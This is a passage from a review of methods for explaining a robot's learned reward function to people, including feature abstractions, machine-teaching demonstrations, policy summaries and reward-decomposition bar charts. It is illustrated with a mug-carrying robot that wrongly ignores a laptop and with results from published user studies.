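The second row shows the grouping that "closeness to things" produced, since it gave A and C the same description. Someone who knows only that a route is A or C does best to predict the average of their scores, −9, which is wrong by 5 points for each. The squared errors of 25, 25 and 0 average 16.7, which is nearly as bad as having no information at all.

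The method picks the third row instead. Because it works from the reward the robot actually has, it won't readily merge a laptop that the robot ignores with a person that the robot avoids. The resulting explanation lists the flight over the laptop among the acceptable routes, which is a good clue that something is wrong. A hand-made grouping reflects what its designer thinks belongs together, and the designer may share the owner's assumptions about laptops.

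But the owner still can't tell from the winning grouping whether the robot will take A or B. The distortion is only 0.7 because the two scores are close, yet the choice between them determines whether the robot carries coffee over the laptop. Grouping by similar reward generally carries this risk. The robot picks the option with the highest score, and that option is most likely to be grouped with those that score just below it. The average error can therefore be tiny even when people can't tell from the grouping which option the robot will pick.

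To make the heat maps for their grid and colour experiments, Sanneman and colleagues listed every possible input with its reward, which gave the joint probability distribution of X and Y. They passed this to an existing program, embo, which returned groupings at different points on the trade-off, from coarse to fine.

### Workload in the grid and colour tasks

Finer groupings of this kind have higher complexity and lower distortion, so an experiment that used only these maps couldn't have separated the two effects. The researchers also generated maps for the wrong target, such as a square's horizontal position. Maps of horizontal position divide the grid into vertical strips, and adding strips makes them more complex without making them much better at predicting the reward. Three targets and five levels of complexity gave 15 maps for each reward, and the researchers recruited enough people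 to get at least three responses to each map.

In the grid task, each participant saw one map of the random grid and one of the smooth grid. In the colour task, the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. One version used the blue value directly, while the other divided the blue scale into eight bands and gave neighbouring bands very different rewards. After each scenario, people answered the feature-ranking and best-demonstration questions and filled in the NASA-TLX. The analysis included 45 people in each task.

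| Reward | Complexity and workload | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Smooth grid | 0.23 (not significant) | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Smooth colours | 0.24 (not significant) | −0.47 | not significant |
| Scattered colours | 0.18 (not significant) | −0.40 | not significant |

All the numbers are rank correlations. The link between complexity and workload was clear in only one of the four cases, although it had the expected direction in all of them. One reason may be that people use workload scales differently, and someone who calls everything exhausting adds noise to a comparison between individuals. Each participant had rated two scenarios, so Sanneman and colleagues fitted a model to the combined data from each task that allowed for such personal differences. Complexity then had a significant effect on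 workload in both tasks. The fitted lines were:

Grid: workload = 79.80 + 33.50 × complexity

Colours: workload = 156.23 + 39.43 × complexity

In the grid task, going from two equal regions (1 bit) to eight (3 bits) raises the predicted workload substantially, from 113 to 180. In the colour task, the predicted workload is already 156 for a map with a single region, which conveys no information. That is higher than the 147 predicted for a grid map with four equal regions. Different people did the two tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the task and the layout of the explanation can affect workload as much as the amount of information in it.

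In the grid task, the heat map covered the same squares that people had to plan a path through, while in the colour task it covered a chart of 122 colours. People had to find each sample's colour on the chart, look up its value and apply it to a separate grid. For the mug robot, this is a reason to mark the table itself, perhaps by projecting colours onto it, instead of printing weights on a screen across the room.

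The extra step may also explain why better colour maps didn't reliably lead to better paths. Sanneman and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the paths were too easy to guess. Some participants found the best path with maps that told them nothing. The data don't show which explanation is right. A better display would fix a problem with the layout, but if the paths were too easy to guess, people may have understood the good maps without the test detecting it.

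The very strong correlations for feature ranking also need careful interpretation. People ranked squares or colours with the map still in front of them. Anyone who copied the order off the map would get a score that depended almost entirely on how good the map was, so a correlation near −1 mainly shows that people can read heat maps. It also confirms that a poor abstraction misleads people who read it correctly. It doesn't show that they could remember the reward later, when the mug was already moving.

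Feature-ranking correlations were stronger for smooth rewards than for scattered ones in both tasks, which suggests that abstraction works better for smooth rewards. It may therefore suit some of a robot arm's features better than others. Distance to a person varies smoothly and divides naturally into "near" and "far". Objects on a table are more like the scattered colours. A laptop and a closed book are similar in size and shape, but spilled hot coffee would do serious damage only to the laptop.

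### Choosing how much to say

Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a designer decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding level of complexity, and then choose the explanation with the least distortion at that level. A technician with time to check the robot might get an explanation with eight groups, while a busy owner might get one with three.

Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line relationship may not hold for the simplest explanations, which can be so coarse that they're harder to interpret. Designers may also choose detailed explanations that users find exhausting. They also note that some researchers think approximate, after-the-fact explanations should be avoided altogether, but reply that such explanations still have practical value because so many systems come with no explanation at all.

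The objection is stronger when the purpose is to catch a wrong goal. The owner can't tell whether an odd-looking summary reflects the reward or the summarising, and a summary that looks fine may have averaged the mistake away. With a linear reward, an easy remedy is to let the owner expand any group and see the weights inside. Expanding "closeness to things −2.5" would show "laptop 0, person −5", but the owner has little reason to expand it if the display looks fine.

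### Naming a single feature on a real arm

All of this evidence on workload comes from one line of work that Sanneman took part in throughout. The closest studies from 2026 test a very short feature-space explanation on people, but they don't replicate that work.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug past a laptop and a person. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, showed the route it currently thought best, or named the one feature it was unsure about, for example with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." Every participant experienced all three conditions. In the third condition, the robot names only one of its features, chosen for the robot's uncertainty about it instead of the size of its weight. This tells people where the robot needs help but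 leaves out its current estimate of the weight.

Naming the feature led to better learned rewards than giving no guidance or having people watch the robot. The researchers had also expected it to reduce workload, since people would have less to think about. Average NASA-TLX scores were 25.6 with the named feature, 28.1 with no guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot, but the differences were not significant. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction. Merker and colleagues also point out that participants had to push the same arm through the same motion three times in every condition, so most of the effort was the same. Demonstrations took about 15 to 17 seconds in all three conditions.

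Five participants preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two found that knowing exactly what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about how to correct it. The explanation was a single sentence and took almost no effort to read, but deciding what to do about it did take effort, which a measure of the explanation's complexity doesn't include.

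The approach depends on the robot picking the right feature. The robot measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. Wide variation suggests neglect, because people who are paying attention to the laptop, for example, tend to keep the mug at a fairly consistent distance from it. In the user study, the robot always named the correct feature, so the results don't show how often it would name the wrong one. The measure would probably also mislead the robot if there was no laptop on the table during teaching, because the laptop feature would never vary and so would look carefully controlled.

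In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues apply the same idea to preference questions. The robot shows two routes, asks which the person prefers and says which features to concentrate on. This also improved the learned reward in a user study. The benefit was larger when the robot started by treating the neglected features as unknown, instead of relying on what the demonstrations seemed to imply about them.

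### Larger and less tidy rewards

The exact information bottleneck needs a list of every possible input. A 5×5 grid has 25 and the colour task had 122, but a seven-joint arm with only ten positions per joint has ten million configurations, not counting the positions of a laptop or a person in the scene. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that exact methods may not scale and suggest approximate versions that might, but they haven't tested those as explanations.

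The grid and colour tasks were also simpler in structure than the mug task. Each square or colour had a single value, so people only had to add up values along a path, without weighing a spill against a detour. A participant who could understand "this square is worth 0.5" might still struggle with "tilt −4, path length −1", because the meaning of those numbers depends on how each feature is measured and how much it can change.

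Some rewards can't be expressed as a list of separate weights. For example, the owner may mind a full mug passing over the laptop but not an empty one. A linear reward can handle this with an extra feature, such as the amount of coffee multiplied by closeness to the laptop. But if every pair of features might interact, a reward with four features needs up to six extra weights, and one with eight needs up to 28, for a total of 36. Many of these weights would apply to products that are hard to picture. A weight of 0 would also no longer mean that the feature has no effect. "Laptop: 0" could be correct as long as the weight for coffee near the laptop, perhaps twenty lines further down, is not 0.

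## Showing behaviour from which people can infer the reward

If a list of a robot's reward weights would be long or confusing, the robot can show people its behaviour instead. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* predicts that feature-space explanations, which describe the reward's features and weights, will work better when the reward and the environment are simple, and that policy-space explanations, which show behaviour, will work better when they're complicated. But people who are shown behaviour have to infer the reward themselves, and much of what a robot does reveals little about it.

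To choose what the robot should show, researchers borrow from machine teaching, which studies how to choose examples for a learner whose learning method is known. They assume that the viewer infers the reward from the robot's behaviour, roughly as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does. They then calculate what the viewer would believe after each possible demonstration, and have the robot give the ones that bring this belief closest to its actual reward.

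### What one clip can tell the owner

Suppose the mug robot's owner believes the robot has either the weights the owner wants, (−4, −3, −5, −1), or the faulty ones with a 0 for the laptop, and thinks the two are equally likely. The owner assumes the robot chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. One clip shows the robot taking route A, over the laptop, when it could have taken B, the long way round. Another shows it taking B instead of C, past the person, with no laptop nearby.

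| Clip | Probability under the true weights | Probability under the learned weights | Owner's belief in the learned weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.98 |
| B chosen over C, no laptop nearby | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.50 |

The 0.98 comes from Bayes' rule with even priors: 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.018). The second clip leaves the owner exactly where they started.

With only two candidates, one good clip is nearly enough to tell them apart. But the laptop's weight could be any number, and the first clip only shows that it is at least −1, even if the owner knows the other weights and trusts the robot always to take the best route. A better clip would have a direct route that keeps the mug over the laptop for twice as long (a laptop value of 4 instead of 2) and a detour that adds only 1 to the path. If the robot still flies over the laptop, the weight is at least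 −0.25. In another clip, the laptop is off to one side, and flying over it would add 1 to the path. The robot goes straight, so the weight is at most 0.5. The owner now knows that the robot has little preference for or against flying over laptops.

However, a viewer can learn this from the clip with the short detour only if they can see how short the detour was. The demonstrations that narrow down a weight most tend to be ones where the robot's decision was close, and a viewer may not notice that it was close.

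### Exact and approximate observers

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem with a simulated self-driving car that shared a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. The car's reward had five features, including distance to the other vehicle, acceleration and turning, and the researchers set the weights so that the car wasn't overly cautious around other traffic. They could choose examples from 21,216 traffic situations. In most of them, the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle, so its behaviour revealed little about how it traded safety against speed.

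An exact observer rules out every reward function under which the car's trajectory isn't optimal. The algorithm picked only one example for this observer, because every other candidate reward would have produced at least slightly different driving in that situation. A person would probably miss such small differences.

Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled approximate observers, who judge a candidate reward by how close its best trajectory is to the one they saw. "Close" could mean that the two trajectories score almost the same under the candidate reward, that they look alike on the road, or that they follow the same strategy, such as merging in front of the other car. Some of these observers rule out a candidate when the match is poor, while others only lower its probability. The version that lowers probabilities according to score is equivalent to the Boltzmann model used for the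 mug.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and showed each of them examples chosen for one of these observers. In each of six new situations, participants then picked which of four trajectories matched the car's driving style. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, gaining that many points if they were right and losing that many if they were wrong. After an attention check, 161 people remained.

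People did best with examples chosen for an observer who compares how trajectories look and drops the poor matches. They did significantly better than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact observer (p = 0.025). The number of examples is unlikely to explain this, since it barely correlated with performance across conditions (r = 0.03). But Huang and colleagues picked this observer as the best of five using the same data, which biases the comparison in its favour. Examples chosen by score did worst on average, although the differences between the kinds of closeness were only marginally significant. The owner's 0.98 is therefore best read as what an ideal viewer would conclude.

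Chosen examples should also work better than random ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues showed another 33 people the car in eight random situations. People who saw the best set of chosen examples did better than this group, but not significantly (p = 0.23).

The reason was that people who had seen the car merge behind another vehicle, but never in front, tended to think that it always merged behind. When the right answer was to merge in front, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. Huang and colleagues therefore added a coverage term to the algorithm, which makes it show any strategies it has left out once further examples would teach little about the reward. In a test on 63 more people, chosen examples with coverage beat the random ones (p = 0.049), while random examples with coverage did not (p = 0.159). The first result is only just significant, and Huang and colleagues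 did not correct it for the number of comparisons.

The mug robot's owner could make the same mistake. After seeing only the robot pass over the laptop, they may conclude that it always takes the shortest path and expect it to brush past people too. A clip of the robot detouring round a person would correct this, even though it contains no information about laptops.

### Demonstrations for human learners

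*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) measures how informative a demonstration is by its behaviour equivalence class, the set of all weights under which the demonstrated behaviour would still be optimal. If the other weights are known, the class for moving the mug over the laptop is every laptop weight of −1 or higher. The smaller the class, the more an ideal viewer learns. An existing algorithm, SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching), looks for the fewest demonstrations that together narrow the class as far as possible.

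Lee and colleagues tested whether such demonstrations suit people. Participants watched an agent in simple grid games, for example delivering a package while avoiding mud, and then had to produce the best route in new layouts. In the first study, with 54 people, those who saw SCOT's demonstrations found the best route 61% of the time. The figure was 65% for those who saw moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for those who saw the least informative ones. These differences weren't significant, but SCOT's demonstrations didn't show the advantage that theory predicts, and participants rated them as the least informative. Each person saw only two or three demonstrations per game, which may be too few for people who benefit from repetition.

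The second study, with 108 people, used five demonstrations per game. People learned just as well when the demonstrations went from hard to easy as when they went from easy to hard, although Lee and colleagues had expected the easy-to-hard order to work better. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations got 46% correct, compared with 34% for those who had worked up from easy ones. Performance on the hardest tests also rose from 31% to 45% when the researchers removed clutter and kept consecutive scenes as similar as possible, so that whatever changed the agent's behaviour stood out. For the mug, this suggests showing the same table twice, once with a laptop and once without.

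In the follow-up *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) consider what the viewer expected to see. People learn from a demonstration by comparing it with alternatives, or counterfactuals. Standard IRL generates these by changing one action and then following the robot's own policy, which can produce odd routes that avoid some mud and then go through the rest. A person is more likely to compare the demonstration with what they thought the robot would do.

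Suppose a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. The viewer learns that mud is worse than two steps, but not how much worse. If a detour would take four extra steps the next time, the viewer may well expect the robot to avoid the mud again. But the robot drives straight through, because it treats mud as only as bad as three steps. The surprised viewer learns that mud is less bad than four steps.

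The algorithm keeps an estimate of which weights the viewer still considers possible. It samples sets of weights from this estimate, works out which route a viewer would expect under each set, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most sets. Then it updates the estimate and repeats. A mug robot using this method would probably soon show its route over the laptop, because the viewer may expect it to avoid laptops. The robot can choose this demonstration without detecting that its reward is wrong, as long as it allows for a viewer who imagines a different reward.

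The experiment had 216 participants, who again watched agents in grid games. The researchers dropped four as outliers. On hard tests, 44% of answers were correct with the new method and 37% with the old one. On easy tests, the new method did worse (83% against 90%), and the overall difference was not significant. Participants also found the new method more mentally demanding. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

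The algorithm used the same estimate for everyone and never checked what each participant had learned. According to *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), a later study by the same group improved people's predictions by adding feedback on tests during the lessons.

In both grid-game papers, the researchers told participants which features mattered, so participants had to infer only the weights. An owner at home isn't told the features, so someone who has never wondered how the robot treats laptops may watch it carry a mug over one and reasonably conclude that its reward favours short routes. A caption naming the features would help. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues that suggests people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward.

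### Inferring a reward or copying a pattern

All these methods assume that viewers infer a reward and then plan with it to predict what the robot will do. Viewers could instead predict that the robot will do whatever it did in the most similar scene they remember. Researchers call this imitation learning, and it doesn't require inferring a reward. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested which of these approaches people use.

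In simulations, one program chose examples and another played the learner. The second program's predictions were usually much better when the examples had been chosen for the kind of learner it was playing. Then 147 people saw a summary of an agent's policy, chosen for one of two kinds of learner, and predicted what the agent would do in nine new situations. Some people saw an agent choosing drug treatments in a disguised HIV simulator, and others saw one moving across a grid of coloured tiles.

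| Task | Described imitation | Described inferring a reward | Accuracy, summary made for imitation | Accuracy, summary made for IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 78% | one person | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Coloured grid | 15% | 27% | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The difference in accuracy was significant only for HIV treatment, where people had little information except how similar two bar charts looked. In the grid task, people who described inferring a reward were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. This doesn't prove that inferring a reward works better, because people who were good at the task may also have been better at explaining what they did. Most people's descriptions of how they did the grid task were too vague to classify.

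Some participants also considered features that the agent didn't use. A few thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by tile colour. An observer model with the right method of inference but the wrong features will still lead to the wrong examples.

Later studies also found signs of reward inference. In their 2021 experiments, Lee and colleagues had two raters independently classify 47 comments from participants. The raters labelled 25 and 27 comments as resembling IRL, and 7 and 9 as resembling imitation. But the tutorials had explained that the agent collects rewards and penalties, which may have encouraged participants to think in those terms. Participants in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* also often talked about the rewards or costs of reaching different parts of the environment.

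The distinction matters for catching a wrong reward. An owner who imitates can correctly learn from one clip that the mug will pass over a laptop in the middle of the table. But they may not realise that, if the robot treats laptops and tablets as the same feature, the mug will also pass over a tablet on a different table.

### Policy summaries

Machine teaching needs a model of the viewer. Policy summaries can do without one by showing the moments that matter most to the agent. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as

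I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where both the maximum and the minimum are over the available actions a. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A state is important if the worst action there would cost the agent a lot compared with the best. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, keeps the most important states it finds, and shows each one as part of a short clip. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which leaves room for different kinds of situation.

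Amir and Amir tested summaries of three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison, for example in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

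These agents all played for the same score, and the better ones had simply practised longer. Judging skill is different from finding out whether an agent has the wrong goal, and for that purpose the definition of importance has a serious weakness: the Q-values come from the agent's own reward. Here are three scenes for the mug robot, treating each route as a single action:

| Scene | Choice of routes | Robot's scores | Importance by the robot's weights | Importance by the owner's weights |
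|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no laptop | B or C | −6, −14 | 8 | 8 |
| Clear table | path length 4 or 7 | −4, −7 | 3 | 3 |
| Laptop, no person | A or B | −4, −6 | 2 | 4 |

A two-clip summary would leave out the laptop scene. The owner would see a robot that keeps away from people and doesn't waste time, which is what they want. If they could rank the scenes by their own weights, the laptop scene would come second. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might not help either, because the laptop scene probably most resembles the clear table scene and scores lower, 2 against 3.

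If the path around the laptop were no longer than the path over it, the scene would have an importance of 0 under the robot's reward and 6 under the owner's. When a robot has wrongly learned to ignore a feature, that feature adds nothing to the importance the robot assigns to a scene. Policy summaries can therefore expose a large, unwanted penalty but are likely to leave out a feature that the robot wrongly ignores. Displays that list only the largest weights have the same weakness.

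Amir and Amir note that poor agents may not recognise the states people care about, and suggest combining the judgments of several agents. That would help in the mug example only if some of the other robots had learned to take laptops into account. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents that behave alike in important states can have similar summaries even when their overall ability differs greatly.

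Machine teaching is better suited to this error. If "laptop" is one of the features, an algorithm that tries to convey all the weights has to include a scene with a laptop, because the viewer couldn't otherwise learn that weight.

### Contrasts and written descriptions

An explanation can also describe behaviour in words or diagrams. A contrastive policy explanation describes only how the robot's policy differs from one the person already knows. In the mug example, it might be "the robot does what you would do, except that it flies over laptops", which is short and would expose the mistake immediately.

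Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether people find contrastive explanations easier than complete ones. Participants memorised a simple rule that a character called Alice followed to move through a maze. They then used decision trees to predict another agent's moves. A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch, while some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice". The researchers varied the size of both kinds of tree.

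When the complete tree was the same size as the contrastive one or smaller, people were generally faster with it or found it easier. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, there was no significant difference. Looking up what Alice would do seems to take enough effort to cancel out the benefit of a shorter explanation. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could read such trees fairly well. The policies were also randomly generated rules that weren't optimised for any particular reward, so the study can't show whether contrasts help people infer one.

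A more basic difficulty with the mug is that the robot would need to know what the owner would do in order to produce that ideal sentence. Its best guess comes from the reward it learned from the owner. According to that reward, the owner would also carry the mug over the laptop, so the robot would find no difference to report.

The explanation format people prefer isn't always the one that helps them most. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) gave 231 people explanations of a simulated self-driving car's policy as a decision tree, text or a program. People rated text as significantly more usable than the tree, but predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree.

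### Showing successes and failures during teaching

In the work described so far, the robot's reward stayed fixed while people watched. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) instead showed people what a robot had learned from them while they were still teaching it. The robot was simulated on a laptop screen, and its task was to reach a goal from anywhere on a grid.

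Participants gave five demonstrations per round. The system used IRL to infer a reward from them and calculated a policy. It then simulated the policy from different starting points and sorted the routes into successes, which ended at a goal the person had demonstrated, and failures. One group watched five of these routes after every round, with successes and failures in roughly the same proportion as in the full set. The other group saw none until the end. Both groups saw a performance score, the percentage of starting squares from which the robot succeeded.

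Of the 26 participants, everyone who watched the routes taught the robot to succeed from every square. In the other group, six people were still teaching when they reached ten rounds, and four of those six never got the robot to 100% success. Watching the routes also improved people's predictions of what the robot would do. At the end, people who had watched them predicted 4.0 out of 5 actions correctly on average, compared with 3.3 in the other group. They were also better at predicting which goal the robot would reach, averaging 4.8 compared with 3.9, although the researchers had to leave six people out of that comparison because of a data-processing error.

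Participants' comments suggest why the clips helped. One person who didn't see them noticed no change in the score and gave up. Another, who had watched the routes, realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side" and knew where to demonstrate next. But the group with clips didn't report understanding the robot better than the group without, and both rated the mental demand similarly.

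Where a clip starts probably matters. Gu and colleagues cite experiments by Sena and Howard in which clips improved people's teaching only if they showed how well the robot's learning generalised. Clips that started from places people had already taught, or had chosen themselves, did not significantly improve it. An owner who picks which scenes to watch is likely to pick ones they have already thought about.

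The study can't show whether people would notice that the robot had learned the wrong preferences. The grid had two goals, and the researchers told participants to demonstrate the preferred one whenever it was close enough. But a route counted as a success if it ended at either goal, provided the person had demonstrated both. A robot that always went to the less preferred goal could therefore score 100%, and every clip of it would be labelled a success.

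## Breaking expected reward into its components

The mug robot's owner has to work out what the robot will do from a list of weights, or why it did something from a clip. Reward decomposition splits the score behind a single decision into named parts. Researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used the idea for explanation by having programmers label the kinds of reward in their code. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) then worked out how to learn the parts correctly and how to summarise them.

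The reward is a sum over components c:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

The agent learns a separate Q-function for each component. Q_c(s, a) counts only future rewards of type c. The sum of these values is the ordinary Q-value, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum. To explain why it prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the method subtracts one set of values from the other:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

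Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full set of differences a reward difference explanation (RDX) and draw it as a bar chart. Positive bars are reasons for a₁ and negative bars are reasons against it.

The bars describe particular actions, whereas a list of weights describes the reward itself. With a linear reward, each feature can be a component. Treating each of the mug's routes as a single action gives:

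| Component | A, learned weights | B, learned weights | A − B, learned weights | A − B, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | −4 | −6 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | −4 | −6 | +2 | −4 |

The robot prefers A by 2 points, all of them from path length. Under the true weights, the laptop component would lower A's score by 6 points and B would win by 4. But the owner sees only the bar for path length, and a shorter path seems a sensible reason to prefer A.

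The laptop, tilt and person bars are all empty. The tilt and person bars should be, because neither route tilts the mug or goes near anyone, but the laptop bar is empty because its weight is 0. The owner can't tell the difference from the chart, since an empty bar can mean that the robot expects none of a feature or that it gives the feature no weight. The plain list of weights is better here because the laptop's weight is the only 0 on it. Bar height can also mislead, because each bar combines a feature's weight with how much of that feature the robot expects. Path length has the only visible bar, even though its weight is the smallest apart from the laptop's.

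### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A chart with four bars is easy to read, but some rewards have many more components. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had over ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. Let d be the total size of all the negative differences. Then

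MSX⁺ = the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than d

If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen. A program can find this set by adding positive reasons, largest first, until they outweigh the drawbacks.

A second set contains the drawbacks that make all of those reasons necessary. Let v be the sum of the differences in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. Then

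MSX⁻ = the smallest set of negative components whose total size is more than v

Suppose the robot compares a long, careful route with a short, careless one. These are the differences in favour of the careful route, for a robot with the right weights and for the faulty one:

| Component | Right weights | Faulty weights |
|---|---|---|
| Person | +5 | +5 |
| Laptop | +3 | 0 |
| Tilt | +2 | +2 |
| Path length | −6 | −6 |
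| Total | +4 | +1 |

Both robots take the careful route, and both have d = 6 and v = 5. MSX⁺ is person and laptop (5 + 3 = 8) for the robot with the right weights, and person and tilt (5 + 2 = 7) for the faulty robot. Because v is 5, MSX⁻ is path length for both.

The faulty robot would therefore explain that avoiding the person and keeping the mug level outweigh the longer path. That is accurate, and the owner would agree with every word. A component worth 0 can't help to outweigh anything, so it never appears in a minimal explanation. Shortening the chart removes the empty laptop bar, which was the only clue. (For A against B, which has no drawbacks, Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the MSX as empty, although their formula as written would return path length.)

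### Making the parts describe the same future

An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), updates each component as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that component alone. For a robot with the right weights choosing between routes A, B and C, HRA would estimate path length at −4 (as on A or C), the laptop component at 0 (as on B or C) and the person component at 0 (as on A or B). The bars would show a combination of values that no route has. They would total −4, while the best real route scores −6.

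Juozapaitis and colleagues' method, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the next action with the highest total, a⁺, and then moves every component towards

R_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

where s′ is the next state. They prove that the components converge to the correct values when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, and they extend the method to neural networks without such a proof.

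In their grid game, an HRA agent standing directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall until the game ended. The reward bars showed that it did this because its gold component predicted gold from later moves that the agent was never going to make. In a moon-landing game, the bars showed that the agent's choices near the landing pad depended, surprisingly, almost entirely on bonus rewards meant to guide learning, such as one for being close to the pad, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. These examples are encouraging, but the people who used the bars to find these faults were experts who knew roughly what the bars should look like.

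### Reward bars for people without AI training

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who were not computer science majors and had not taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and had to attack one of four objects. Its reward had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. A control group got no explanation, while other groups got reward bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates), or both.

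At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, also scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). The bars probably helped, but the study doesn't show that they're enough by themselves.

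The scoring may also have favoured the people who saw bars predicting the agent's score. According to the longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), participants earned a quarter of the basic marks for writing that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars.

One finding resembles the mug owner's problem. The bars for harming friendly units were strongly negative even when the agent was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned with SARSA, an algorithm whose estimates include the effects of random moves made while exploring, so the bars reflected accidental attacks on friends that no longer happened after training. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, pointed out that the agent was overestimating this risk. Most people who saw the bars didn't mention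 it. Noticing a large bar that should have been small is also easier than noticing an empty one that should have been large, as the mug's owner had to do.

The prediction results were less encouraging, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Having both explanations also added more time than the bars and maps added separately, combined, and people with both accounted for 63% of the timeouts. At another decision, everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed to see how much the agent was attending to its own health, which was not labeled on any of the six bars.

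### Combining bars with policy summaries

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so someone must choose which decisions to show. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, the method that picks the moments when an agent's choice matters most to its score. Participants saw scenes from the agent's play, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. They then compared pairs of reward components and judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them.

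After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. Bars improved accuracy in both games, however the researchers picked the scenes (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only without bars. Overall, combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS was no better than combining them with random scenes.

The combination looked more useful for agents whose top two priorities were close, such as a highway agent that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes.

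| What participants saw | Success, highway agent | Success, Pac-Man agent that preferred blue ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars | 55% | 31% |

The confidence intervals for the two bar conditions overlap for both agents, so this is weak evidence at most. People who saw bars were more accurate than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but no more confident or satisfied.

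Septon and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people can read an agent's priorities from bars, but their design has weaknesses. Participants with bars saw still images, while the others saw videos, so the bars weren't the only difference. In Pac-Man, the researchers decided what each agent preferred partly from its Q-values. The bars displayed those same values, so they showed participants some of the information used to set the correct answers. The agents had also learned with HRA, and Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that HRA's components may not match what the agent goes on to do.

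### Splitting the reward by time

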